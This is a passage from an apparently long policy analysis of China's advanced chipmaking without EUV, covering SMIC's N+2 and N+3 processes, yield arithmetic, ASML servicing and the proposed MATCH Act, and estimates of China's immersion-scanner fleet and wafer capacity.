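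Factories with EUV use multi-patterning too. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems' *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) says EUV will not replace multi-patterning, and forecasts double patterning with EUV as logic shrinks further. China is at a disadvantage because, without EUV, it has to start multi-patterning at a pitch three times coarser than factories with EUV do.

The lack of EUV also matters more for some types of chip than others. It barely affects flash memory, which gains capacity by adding layers. DRAM makers elsewhere have begun using EUV, according to IRDS, but DRAM's finest features are coarser than those of logic chips. STEEL's laboratory found CXMT memory packaged in late 2025 inside some Kirin 9030 phones, and judged it roughly equal to other makers' "1z" generation. The Samsung memory in other phones of the same series is one generation ahead and has shipped in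 volume since 2022.

### Three generations at SMIC

SMIC calls its advanced processes N+1, N+2 and N+3, and has published no roadmap that matches them to 7, 6 or 5 nm. To work out how they compare, outsiders have to buy phones that contain the chips and take the chips apart. A teardown can show how big the features are and often how the factory made them, but not the yield.

Chips made with SMIC's N+1 process were on sale in 2022. N+2 followed in the Kirin 9000S, the chip in Huawei's 2023 phone, and Patel and colleagues judged it "a true 7nm process in terms of density". N+2 is reputed to be a close copy of TSMC's first 7 nm process, N7, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. TSMC had made N7 without EUV. Patel and colleagues say TSMC used the NXT:1980i, a scanner SMIC could also buy, to reach more than 100,000 wafers a month at very high yield. N+2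 surprised many people in Washington, but TSMC's production of N7 had made it predictable. The finest wires in N+2 had a pitch of about 40 nm, which double patterning can produce.

N+3 was a harder step. TechInsights, the best-known teardown company, identified it in December 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the chip in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). According to the STEEL Team and colleagues, SMIC cut the height of the basic logic cell from 252 to 228 nm and the spacing of the transistor gates by 9.5%, which together fit about 22% more cells into the same area. SMIC also put the gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, whereas TSMC's N6, an improved version of N7, has it to one side.

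Without EUV, SMIC has reached 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre by a standard measure, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, which uses EUV. SMIC's approach required more masks and tighter alignment, and it cost more.

According to STEEL's report, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong's group because the government told it to. If the transfer succeeds, restrictions on SMIC's own factories will cover a smaller share of China's advanced production.

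### Is N+3 a 5 nm process?

According to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, observers disagreed before the teardowns about whether the Kirin 9030 was a 5 nm chip, a 6 nm chip or an improved version of N+2. Node names are only labels, so a fair test compares N+3 with the processes other foundries sell under the same node name.

STEEL's report implies that TSMC's 5 nm process, N5, has about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, which would make N+3 about 18% less dense. TechInsights measured the chip separately and found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of both TSMC and Samsung. In 2023 Patel and colleagues forecast that N+3 would be a 5 nm process with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, and that a chip would appear in 2025 or 2026. The chip appeared when they predicted, but its density was about 13% below 130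 million.

The best argument for a smaller number is the 32.5 nm pitch of the lowest wiring layer, which is tighter than the 36 nm in current Intel processors made on 18A, a far more advanced process. But the wires at the 32.5 nm pitch only connect parts within a cell, and the STEEL Team and colleagues themselves call the comparison cherry-picked.

Chip performance is weaker evidence of SMIC's manufacturing ability, because it also depends on Huawei's designers. Still, the Kirin 9030 Pro performs like the chips in flagship Android phones from about three years earlier. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's.

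"6 nm" is therefore about right for N+3 if it refers only to density, but "5 nm" is not a fair label. A writer who uses "5 nm" in a headline is probably either repeating a rumour or describing a process still in development.

### Why a good phone chip proves little about AI chips

Whatever the label, a process is useful for AI only if large dies survive it. The simplest model treats fatal defects as specks that fall on the wafer at random. The share of dies that escape is then:

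yield = exp(−area × defect density)

where area is the die's area in square centimetres, defect density is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre, and exp means a power of the number e, about 2.718. Doubling the area squares the yield, so 50% becomes 25%.

This example compares a phone chip with an AI die, both at an assumed defect density of 0.2 per square centimetre. The phone chip is the size of the Kirin 9030, about 140 mm². The AI die is 800 mm², close to the largest area an ASML scanner can expose at once, 858 mm² (26 × 33 mm).

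| | Phone chip | Large AI die |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 1.4 cm² | 8 cm² |
| Yield | exp(−0.28) = 76% | exp(−1.6) = 20% |
| Whole dies on a 300 mm wafer | about 450 | about 65 |
| Working dies per wafer | about 340 | about 13 |

The AI die is less than six times as big as the smaller die, but a wafer gives only one twenty-sixth as many working ones. The same process has a 76% yield for the smaller die and a 20% yield for the AI die, so a yield figure is almost meaningless without the die size.

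In some ways, the model underestimates the yield of large dies. Real defects cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and AI chips contain many identical cores, so a designer can include spares and switch off the faulty ones. But the model also leaves out losses from chips that work yet run too slowly or too hot to sell, which pushes its estimate up.

A designer can also avoid large dies. If two 400 mm² dies replace one of 800 mm², each has a yield of 45%, and the wafer gives about 32 good pairs instead of 13 good large dies. Packaging the pairs will lose some of that gain. The option of using smaller dies explains why TechInsights appeared to change its mind. In March, its *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that N+3 would not be viable for data center AI chips, because their dies are so much larger than a phone chip's. In May, its *The $100 Billion Question*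 (2026) suggested that smaller dies with advanced packaging would allow "reasonable yields" and large volumes. Both can be true, and a company in Huawei's position would probably use smaller dies with advanced packaging.

### What anyone knows about SMIC's yield and cost

Nobody outside SMIC and its customers has published a measured yield. The numbers in circulation come from hearsay, rumour or inference.

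The oldest estimate, by Patel and colleagues, is also the most carefully argued. Their sources in China told them that N+2 had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre in 2023, roughly twice TSMC's figure for N5 and N6. They admitted that hearsay was not enough and added two pieces of indirect evidence. Published images of the transistors and wiring looked clean and even, which they thought unlikely in a low-yield process. Phones with the chip also seemed to perform much alike, which suggested that Huawei was not lowering its standards to use up poor chips. They therefore dismissed as "nonsense" some commentators' suggestion that the yield was 10%.

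The evidence on yields for newer processes is worse. PhoneArena's *China's SMIC may have used older lithography gear* reports one analyst's figure of 20%, at 3,000 wafers a month, for Huawei's X90, supposedly a 5 nm chip. Wccftech reports a tipster's claim of 60–70% for SMIC's 5 nm process, and another leaker's view that the tipster made it up. Wccftech also says that the X90 is really a 7 nm chip. If so, the 20% figure is for a process the chip does not use.

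| Estimate | Process | How the source got it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.14 defects per cm² | N+2 (2023) | Remarks from sources in China, backed by images and phone tests (Patel and colleagues) |
| 20% | Supposed 5 nm | One unnamed analyst (PhoneArena) |
| 60–70% | Supposed 5 nm | A tipster, whom another leaker disputes (Wccftech) |
| As low as 20% | 5 nm in development | A cited estimate, not its own measurement (American Enterprise Institute) |
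| Low for large dies, no figure | N+3 | Inference from the teardown and the newness of the process (TechInsights) |

The size of the disagreement depends on which die the 20% yield refers to, and none of the sources for that figure gives a die size. By the yield formula, 82% of phone-sized dies and 33% of 800 mm² dies would work at 0.14 defects per square centimetre. If 20% is the yield for a phone-sized die, the defect density is about 1.15, and only one 800 mm² die in 10,000 would work. If it is the yield for an 800 mm² die, the density is 0.2, as in the illustration above, and SMIC is doing rather well.

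N+3 probably has a lower yield than N+2 had at the same age, because it adds quadruple patterning in the wiring. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, a TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware, expects "significant yield challenges" for that reason. But Huawei has put N+3 chips in phones on general sale, and even with subsidies it would be hard to keep doing that for long if the yield on a 140 mm² die were very low.

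Cost estimates are a little closer together. Patel and colleagues calculated that doing without EUV at 5 nm would raise lithography costs by 55–60%. Lithography is about 30% of the total cost, so the whole process would cost about 17–18% more, which they rounded to 20%. That figure doesn't include the cost of lower yield. The American Enterprise Institute puts the cost of SMIC's 5 nm process at 40–50% above TSMC's, and Wccftech reports a leaker's figure of 50%. These last two estimates are so similar that they may not be independent.

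The 40–50% figure can hardly be the extra cost of a working chip if the yield is 20%. If TSMC gets an 80% yield from the same die, a wafer that costs 45% more and produces a quarter as many good chips makes each good chip 5.8 times as expensive. Either the figure is the extra cost of processing a wafer, which seems the more natural reading, or the yield is much better than 20%.

### Ways past N+3

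SMIC can still shrink its chips without EUV. The STEEL Team and colleagues sketch a possible N+4 process with shorter cells and tighter gates, which would reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, enough to justify calling it "5 nm". The third wiring layer would have to shrink from 40 nm to about 35 nm, which would require quadruple patterning, and the second layer might need it too. They consider each change plausible but expect the combination to be harder and take longer than the move from N+2 to N+3. An N+5 process that delivers power from the back of the wafer could reach about 164 million, but it would cost much more than foreign equivalents. Both are engineering estimates by outsiders, not SMIC's plans.

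Huawei has started stacking dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first product to use it is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone chip from autumn 2026. Huawei claims that the technique increases transistor density by 55% on the same process node and cuts power use by 41% to 66% in different parts of the chip (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*).

By Huawei's count, transistor density rises from about 155 million per square millimetre to 238 million, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). (The starting figure is higher than STEEL's 113 million because Huawei counts transistors differently.) But the new chip has two layers of silicon, so each layer averages about 119 million per square millimetre, which is less than before. The two dies measure 120.65 mm² each, or 241 mm² together, against about 140 mm² for the Kirin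 9030. Huawei has fitted more transistors into the same area of a phone's circuit board by using about 70% more silicon.

Stacking may still be worthwhile for Huawei. The brokerage Bernstein, in the same Chinese report, estimates that the chip cuts Apple's lead in phone processors from about four years to three. The second die may also be cheaper to make. A teardown found that it is mostly cache and input-output circuits (Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*), and one commentator who studied the photographs thinks SMIC made it on the older N+2 process. But stacking uses more silicon per chip, so where wafers from advanced factories are scarce, it improves each chip while reducing the number China can make.

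## Engineers, repairs and software

The alignment errors that ASML quotes for its scanners apply to machines in good repair. SMIC's multi-patterning works only while its scanners stay close to those figures. To keep them there, a factory needs trained engineers, spare parts, software and settings for each manufacturing step, much of which does not come with the machine. Governments have restricted some of these but done little to restrict others.

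### What a factory needs besides the machine

Every manufacturing step has a recipe, which sets the gases, pressure, temperature, power and time for a particular film and pattern. The toolmaker supplies starting values, and its engineers help the factory adjust them, using what they have learned at other factories. Recipes for hundreds of steps have to work together, so a factory can own all the right machines and still have a poor yield.

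A scanner needs regular recalibration and software updates, and parts of its light source, lens and wafer stage (the moving table that holds the wafer) wear out on a known schedule, according to a Chinese news article, 虎嗅网's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). The article says Chinese factories can handle daily upkeep but still depend heavily on ASML to calibrate the core modules, trace difficult faults and repair parts. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories for such work, according to ChinaTalk. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML earned €3.3 billion worldwide, 28% of its revenue, from servicing and upgrading machines it had already sold.

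Companies that design chips also need specialised software, which turns a circuit into patterns for the masks and checks that the factory can print them.

The table shows who may provide this help to a Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips, or to the companies that design chips for it.

| Type of help | American companies and citizens | ASML and Japanese toolmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes, calibration and repairs | Licence needed, usually refused | Mostly allowed |
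| Spare parts | Licence needed, usually refused | Mostly allowed, with licences for some scanners |
| Scanner upgrades | Licence needed for software that helps with multi-patterning | ASML may do basic maintenance but not major upgrades |
| Design software | Licence needed for listed companies, and for designing the newest type of transistor | Not significant suppliers |
| Taking a job at the factory | Licence needed for most technical work | No general ban |

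Ball (2025), a former White House adviser, pointed out in his testimony to Congress, *Export Control Loopholes*, that Chinese companies can legally buy many specialised components, including some that go into EUV scanners. He was worried about Chinese toolmakers buying them, but uncontrolled components can also serve as spare parts.

The limit on upgrades has created a market for other suppliers. Chinese factories have bought second-hand wafer stages, optical parts and sensors, some from scanners dismantled abroad, according to Tom's Hardware. In December 2024 the United States restricted software that unlocks scanner settings useful for multi-patterning. The American Enterprise Institute calls the restriction a speed bump, because Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own tools for making 7 nm chips on older ASML machines.

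### The withdrawal of October 2022

The American rules of October 2022 applied to people as well as goods. From 12 October, a "US person" needed a licence to support production at an advanced Chinese factory, even if all the equipment came from other countries. The term covers American companies, citizens and green-card holders, so a Chinese-born engineer with a green card might have to give up either a job at a Chinese chip factory or the right to live in the United States.

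American toolmakers reacted within days. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lam Research and KLA pulled engineers out of YMTC, the flash-memory maker, and stopped installing new machines and supporting old ones there. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers while it worked out which factories the rule covered. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, took its American staff off development work. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, was a US citizen at the time, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed his nationality as Chinese.

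In October 2023 the Commerce Department narrowed the rule by exempting individual Americans who work for companies based in allied countries, which largely freed ASML's American staff. The rule still applies to American toolmakers as companies.

In December 2022, Commerce put YMTC on the Entity List, which also restricted its supply of parts. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, predicted that YMTC might have to leave the market for advanced flash memory by 2024. YMTC reportedly cut about a tenth of its workforce in early 2023. But by early 2025 it was selling chips with 270 working layers, according to a TechInsights teardown, up from 232 in the generation it had launched just before the rules.

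YMTC's recovery is good evidence that an established factory can survive the loss of American engineers, but weaker evidence of how much the loss slowed the company. Memory prices collapsed that winter and manufacturers elsewhere cut jobs too, so some of the layoffs would probably have happened anyway. YMTC also raised about $7 billion from state-backed investors, could buy many etching and deposition machines from Chinese and Japanese suppliers, and still had ASML to service its scanners.

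SMIC's advanced factories came under the same rule, but SMIC still produced N+2 phone chips in 2023 and N+3 chips in 2025. It had many American machines to maintain. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* describes American equipment as essential to nearly every chip factory in China.

A new factory is more vulnerable. In October 2018 the United States added Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company about to start making DRAM, to its Entity List. American toolmakers' engineers left within days, while Jinhua's machines were still being set up and it had few working recipes of its own. The company did not reach mass production as planned. It also lost its Taiwanese technology partner, UMC, so the engineers' departure was only part of the cause.

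### Design software

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate chip-design software. The first two are Californian, and the third is the US-based software arm of a German group. Since August 2022 the United States has required licences for software used to design gate-all-around transistors, which leading foundries adopted at around 3 nm or below. SMIC does not sell a process that uses these transistors, so this control has had little effect so far. Huawei has faced much broader restrictions since the United States added it to the Entity List in 2019.

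In late May 2025 Commerce sent the three companies letters saying they needed licences to sell design software to China in general, and the companies began cutting off Chinese customers. Commerce withdrew the requirement on 2 July, less than six weeks after its first letter, as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to ease exports of rare earths.

The episode was too short to show what a lasting ban would do. An advanced chip usually takes more than a year to design, and customers could keep using much of the software they had already installed. Huawei's experience is more informative, since it has designed several generations of phone and AI chips under restrictions. But Huawei is rich enough to write some of its own design tools, and a small Chinese chip designer would have a harder time. A software ban would mainly reduce the number and quality of the designs competing for SMIC's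 wafer capacity, and would leave the capacity itself unchanged.

### Hiring people who know how

Chinese companies can also hire engineers who have the knowledge they need. Liang Mong-song, SMIC's co-chief executive, worked at TSMC and Samsung before joining in 2017. In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors charged former Samsung employees with passing DRAM manufacturing secrets to CXMT, and accused one of copying out hundreds of process steps by hand. Earlier that year, Taiwanese investigators alleged that SMIC had used a company registered in Samoa as a front for recruiting engineers in Taiwan.

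Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had worked on China's EUV prototype, some of them under false names. Recruits were offered signing bonuses of 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000).

Export controls do little to stop Chinese factories from hiring non-American engineers. The US-person rule doesn't apply to a Dutch or Korean citizen, who can generally take such a job unless it involves trade secrets or a national law forbids it. The main limit is how much one person can know. A former ASML engineer may understand one part of a scanner very well, but War on the Rocks, an American security publication, argued in July 2026 that anyone copying ASML's machines would also need ASML's suppliers and maintenance skills to compete at scale.

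### The proposal to end service

Fortune reported that American officials were pressing the Dutch in April 2024 to stop ASML from servicing some of the machines it had sold to China. ASML's outgoing chief executive, Peter Wennink, said a ban would barely affect the company's long-term finances because it would apply to only a few Chinese factories (*ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*). That August, *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government would let ASML's licences to maintain and supply parts for its best immersion scanners expire at the end of the year. But ASML was still servicing machines in China in 2026.

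The MATCH Act could end this. According to 虎嗅网, its definition of servicing covers remote diagnosis, software updates, training and process adjustment as well as repairs, so ASML could not get round a ban by advising Chinese technicians over video.

But a licence requirement can still allow repairs. Freifeld, a Reuters reporter, wrote that under a revised U.S. House bill, applications to service equipment would no longer face a policy of denial. A House amendment in June 2026 also called for a presumption of denial for exports to key factories, but only a licensing requirement for servicing. Under that wording, officials could keep approving ASML's repairs.

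Bank of America estimated that a complete ban on selling and servicing immersion scanners in China would cut ASML's revenue by 14–15%. 虎嗅网 at one point mistakenly attributes this whole loss to servicing, but much of it would come from lost sales. Wennink was less worried, but he was discussing a much narrower ban.

### How fast would the scanners decay?

Supporters of a ban often say that ASML's scanners need specialist maintenance about every six months. The evidence for this figure is weak. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes it to one unnamed expert. The American Enterprise Institute repeats the figure but cites CNAS, so it adds no independent evidence.

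CNAS adds that a cut-off would "significantly degrade" China's immersion scanners in a year. FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs the MATCH Act, says it could make Huawei's fleet obsolete "within a few years". ChinaTalk mentions experts who think the machines would be inoperable within a year, but its author doubts that Chinese factories would stop entirely. None of the three gives failure rates. These can't be worked out from maintenance intervals, which don't show how a scanner performs after a service is missed or done by someone else.

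Chinese factories may find it fairly easy to get somebody else to service their machines. According to ChinaTalk, most of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's field engineers in China are local people, and some work for Chinese subcontractors. If the toolmakers left, factories could hire the same engineers at higher pay. For some jobs, ASML sends specialists from abroad, who would be harder to replace.

Christophe Fouquet, ASML's current chief executive, made a similar prediction at an event in November 2026. According to 王 (2026), *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, he guaranteed that another company would start servicing the scanners as soon as ASML stopped. He said this had already happened with other toolmakers' machines and that the factories were still running. He was probably thinking of American machines, in which case the experience of YMTC and SMIC supports his claim. But scanners are harder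 to maintain than most etching or deposition machines, and Fouquet has a large service business to protect.

Parts are the bigger problem. The laser in a scanner wears out, and according to ChinaTalk, a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to replace it if Cymer and Gigaphoton could not. A lens damaged by years of ultraviolet light would be much harder to replace. Chinese factories have stocks of spares, but nobody has published a reliable count, and a total would be of little use without a breakdown by part, because spare lasers can't fix a scanner with a broken stage.

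Factories can also repair machines with parts from broken ones, which can keep many more of them running. Suppose a scanner has five essential modules, and 5% of each type fail beyond repair every year. If every failure puts a whole scanner out of use, 77% of the machines still work after one year and 46% after three. If technicians can build complete scanners from the surviving modules, the figures are 95% and 86%. The failure rate is invented, and real modules are not fully interchangeable because engineers tune them to each machine. The true result would fall between the two cases, and spare parts would raise it.

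Scanners' loss of accuracy may become a problem sooner than breakdowns. A scanner that no longer aligns well enough for SMIC's finest wiring can still print coarser layers or mature chips. The government could also move better-maintained scanners from factories making mature chips to those making advanced ones, although each would need careful recalibration after the move. China's production of mature chips could therefore fall first, even though advanced chips are the target.

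On this evidence, a collapse within a year is unlikely. A gradual loss of output and yield over several years is more plausible, and its speed would depend mainly on the supply of parts. Even a gradual loss would be a tactical gain, perhaps a large one, because a ban on new sales alone leaves the existing scanners in good repair.

### Would China learn from the repairs?

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), an essay by a pseudonymous author who claims 30 years in lithography, makes the most alarming case against a ban. It argues that if ASML left, Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese toolmaker, would have about 350 immersion scanners to service and take apart. It says the data that the scanners generate as they run, which the factories themselves cannot see, would be even more valuable. ASML uses such data to improve its designs, and a Chinese company could use it to build a competing machine.

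Fouquet supports part of this. He says that ASML knows what condition its machines are in because it services them, and that it would lose that control if it left. According to 虎嗅网, he has also argued that once China learned to maintain the scanners independently, it would keep the ability even if the policy changed. Neither point establishes that a company would learn to build a scanner by repairing one. Chinese companies could already dismantle a scanner if they were willing to sacrifice it, and engineers can't learn how to polish a lens from fault records. Those records might help more later, in making a prototype reliable, if Chinese engineers could get access to them.

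CNAS expects the opposite, because China has a limited number of highly skilled lithography engineers, and those repairing old ASML machines can't work on developing new Chinese ones. Both effects could occur, with repairs delaying Chinese toolmakers at first and helping them later. In that case, a service ban could bring a short-term gain but undermine a lasting lead.

ASML's service records would do most to settle the dispute, because they would show how many repairs need staff from outside China, which parts each scanner uses up and how quickly alignment worsens when a service is late. An independent count of Chinese parts stocks and a test of a Chinese-made laser in an ASML scanner over many months of production would also help. The scanners could last for many years without ASML if local engineers already do nearly all the work and Chinese lasers perform well, but the supporters' estimate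 of a few years becomes much more credible if most serious faults require a Dutch specialist or a new lens.

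## How many machines and wafers China has

China's immersion scanners could in theory process a much larger number of advanced wafers than its factories make. No Chinese company publishes its advanced capacity, so outsiders rely on toolmakers' sales, customs data and estimates for individual factories. Sales and customs data show how much equipment China has bought, but only the factory estimates cover how much it can make.

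### What the toolmakers sold

The best sales figures come from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In 2025 it obtained records from ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, which together have 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment. The five companies' revenue from China was $38 billion in 2024, which was 39% of their worldwide revenue and 66% more than in 2022, the year the United States issued its broad controls.

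The $38 billion covers equipment for every kind of chip, as well as repairs and other services. The committee counted sales to factories in China, some of which may belong to foreign companies. For four of the five toolmakers, 45% of their Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024 came from companies that were on a US restricted list by February 2025. That share is only a rough guide to how much equipment went into advanced production, because SMIC and others on the lists also make mature chips, and unlisted companies can pass machines on.

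ASML's records are more useful because they give numbers of machines as well as money. The table combines the committee's figures with later reports.

| Year | China's share of ASML's immersion scanners | Share of all its scanners | Share of its sales by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% | 29% | – |
| 2023 | 45% | 44% | – |
| 2024 | 70% | 59% | 36% or 41% |
| 2025 | about 68% (estimate) | – | 33% |
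| 2026 | – | – | about 20% (ASML forecast) |

China's share of ASML's sales is much higher by number of machines than by value because ASML sells none of its most expensive machines, the EUV scanners, to China. The committee puts the share by value at 36% for 2024, while WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) puts it at 41%. The higher figure probably covers only machine sales, and the lower one all revenue, including service.

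The forecast for 2026 comes from ASML's October results, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). China's spending will probably fall less steeply than its share of ASML's revenue, because ASML's sales elsewhere are growing. If ASML's total revenue rose by a quarter in 2026, a drop in China's share from 33% to 20% would mean that China spent about 24% less. ASML's chief executive said that Chinese demand remained strong and that new factories should support it in 2027 and beyond.

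### What the customs data add

China imported a record $51.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, according to *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026), an analysis of official Chinese statistics by Silverado, an American policy group. That puts 2024 imports at about $49 billion. If the five toolmakers' $38 billion was 80–85% of China's foreign purchases, the total would have been $45–48 billion. The two estimates are fairly close, given that the second includes services and uses the companies' fiscal years.

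Customs officers record the country a machine came from, which may not be the home country of the company that made it. The US share of China's equipment imports fell from 23% in 2016 to 9% in 2025. But the American company Lam builds machines in Malaysia, and two others, Applied Materials and KLA, build them in Singapore, which now sends China more equipment than the United States does. American companies' share of the Chinese market is therefore well above 9%.

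Import records are good for spotting stockpiling. Chinese imports from the Netherlands surged in 2023, shortly before the Dutch controls took effect. *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, by the economist Sander Tordoir for the Centre for European Reform, attributes the jump to ASML's machines. Each scanner costs tens of millions of euros, so even a few dozen extra show up in national trade figures.

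Silverado interprets the 2025 record mainly as a sign that China is still building factories for mature-node chips. That is plausible, but the import figures can't confirm it, because customs forms don't show which factory will use a scanner or which chips it will help make.

### Counting the scanners

The most detailed public count of China's immersion scanners comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS). HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026) dates the analysis to September 2026. According to WinFuture, CTS found that ASML had delivered 343 immersion scanners to China since 2012. Of these, 270 were NXT:1980i machines, the older type that the Netherlands still licenses for many factories. Another 28 were NXT:2000i or NXT:2050i machines, which China can no longer buy. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*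 (Shilov, 2026) highlights the 270 because they can make 7 nm chips.

CTS estimates that China bought about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, so more than half the fleet is less than three years old. CTS puts the total price at more than €11.6 billion, which works out to about €65 million per scanner and €5.8 billion for 2025. That is consistent with Morningstar's estimate that the MATCH Act would threaten €5–7 billion of ASML's annual sales.

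Several reports give the figure of 90 for 2024, but they probably all rely on the same evidence. The American Enterprise Institute calculated it by taking 70% of the 129 immersion scanners that ASML shipped worldwide that year, citing CNAS for the 70%. TrendForce's summary of the CNAS report gives that share alongside the House committee's $38 billion, so CNAS probably took both from the committee, which had ASML's own records. CTS's figure of 89 for 2025 is weaker, because CTS may have assumed that China's share stayed about the same. ASML shipped about 130 immersion scanners that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*, and 89 is 68% of that.

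A count of ASML's sales leaves out Nikon's scanners and machines bought second-hand. Nikon's scanners would probably add little to the count. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts ASML's share of the immersion market at 98.7%. The American Enterprise Institute puts it at 90%, and at that share Nikon could add up to about 40 machines in China.

Much larger numbers usually include machines that can't make advanced chips. SemiWiki quotes the head of ASML China as saying the company would have "close to 1,400" machines there by the end of 2023, but that figure included measuring machines and every type of scanner. By CTS's count, at most 164 of them, or about 12%, were immersion scanners. The 600 in the headline of Shilov's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* is actually the number of DUV scanners ASML planned to be able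 to build each year for the whole world.

A delivered scanner is also not necessarily in use. In November 2026 @lithos_graphein estimated that 350 advanced scanners were "in operation" in China, which looks like the CTS figure rounded up. But CTS counted deliveries, and WinFuture says it is unclear how many of the better machines are still running. Some of those delivered in 2025 may not have started running.

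### The three-year stockpile

News reports in September 2026 said that CXMT and YMTC, China's two big memory makers, had stockpiled enough ASML scanners for the factories they plan to open over about three years. The claim does not cover other Chinese chipmakers. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times and a Chilean article, TransMedia's *CXMT e YMTC ya cuentan con máquinas EUV basadas en ASML* (2026), both credit the Financial Times. The Chilean headline mistakenly says EUV, but the article is about DUV machines.

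SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that one of the companies, CXMT, bought years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on the Entity List. Neither report shows that SMIC has a comparable reserve. The three years would also shrink if the memory makers expanded faster than planned, and the scanners would still need parts and repairs.

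If the Financial Times is right, the stockpile means that a MATCH Act ban on new scanners at the start of 2027 might not slow Chinese memory production until late 2029. The act's limits on other machines or on servicing could slow it sooner.

### From scanners to wafers

The American Enterprise Institute estimates how much the scanners bought in 2024 could produce. The NXT:1980 series can process at least 275 wafers an hour. Running nonstop at that speed, one scanner would complete 2.4 million wafer passes a year (275 × 24 × 365), and 90 would complete 216 million.

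The institute concludes that this is enough for "several million" 7 nm wafers but doesn't state how many passes it assumes per wafer. Fifty immersion passes per wafer is a reasonable figure. SemiAnalysis counted about 40 critical layers in SMIC's 7 nm process in 2023, and the institute says about a dozen layers need double or quadruple patterning. One extra pass for each of those dozen layers brings the total to about 50. Cheaper dry scanners can print the remaining layers.

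90 scanners × 2.4 million passes ÷ 50 passes per wafer = 4.3 million wafers a year, or 360,000 a month

The result is 450,000 wafers a month if each wafer needs 40 passes, and 180,000 if each needs 100, which would mean printing nearly every layer on an immersion scanner.

SMIC's real capacity is far below what China's scanners could theoretically support. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, figures they called conservative. The scanners that China bought in 2024 alone could theoretically support eight times the capacity forecast for the end of 2025. All 343 scanners could support about 1.4 million wafers a month, or about 30 times that forecast.

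### Why SMIC processes so many fewer

Downtime explains some of the gap. Engineers stop scanners for maintenance and calibration, and scanners often sit idle until wafers arrive from other machines. They also run more slowly when a layer needs a higher dose of light or very careful alignment. If we assume scanners average 60% of the ceiling, the 90 machines could process 216,000 wafers a month, which is still almost five times SMIC's forecast capacity.

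Mature chips and memory probably explain much more. The House committee says that Chinese companies bought many NXT:1980i scanners, purportedly for less advanced factories. Memory makers need these scanners too. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026* reports an estimate that CXMT will reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. CXMT's newest kinds of DRAM would need immersion multi-patterning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

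If each DRAM wafer takes 20 immersion passes, which is a guess, CXMT would need about 58 scanners at 60% of the ceiling. SMIC would need only 25 to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month. Memory could easily use more of China's scanners than advanced logic does.

Other machines may be scarcer than scanners. According to the House committee's records, Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together sold $786 million of equipment in 2024 to Chinese companies then on a US restricted list, 56% less than in 2022. ASML sold such companies $2.98 billion and Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion. These sales suggest that a listed factory could add scanners more easily than the etching, deposition and inspection machines in which the American companies specialise.

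That evidence is suggestive at best, because an unlisted company can buy the American machines and share them. SMIC has not disclosed which type of machine limits its advanced production.

Low yield mainly reduces the number of working chips rather than the number of wafers, so it affects this comparison less than people often assume. SMIC's 45,000 wafers a month count as capacity whether or not the chips on them work. Yield affects the number of wafers only indirectly, when technicians have to strip and reprint a badly aligned layer or scrap a wafer halfway through. Both use scanner time without adding a finished wafer.

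No public data show how much each cause contributes. But if SMIC needs about 25 of the country's 343 immersion scanners, the national total probably doesn't limit its advanced production in 2026. A ban on new scanners would then have little immediate effect on SMIC's output, as long as it could get machines from other Chinese factories and keep them running.

### SMIC's capacity and Huawei's factories

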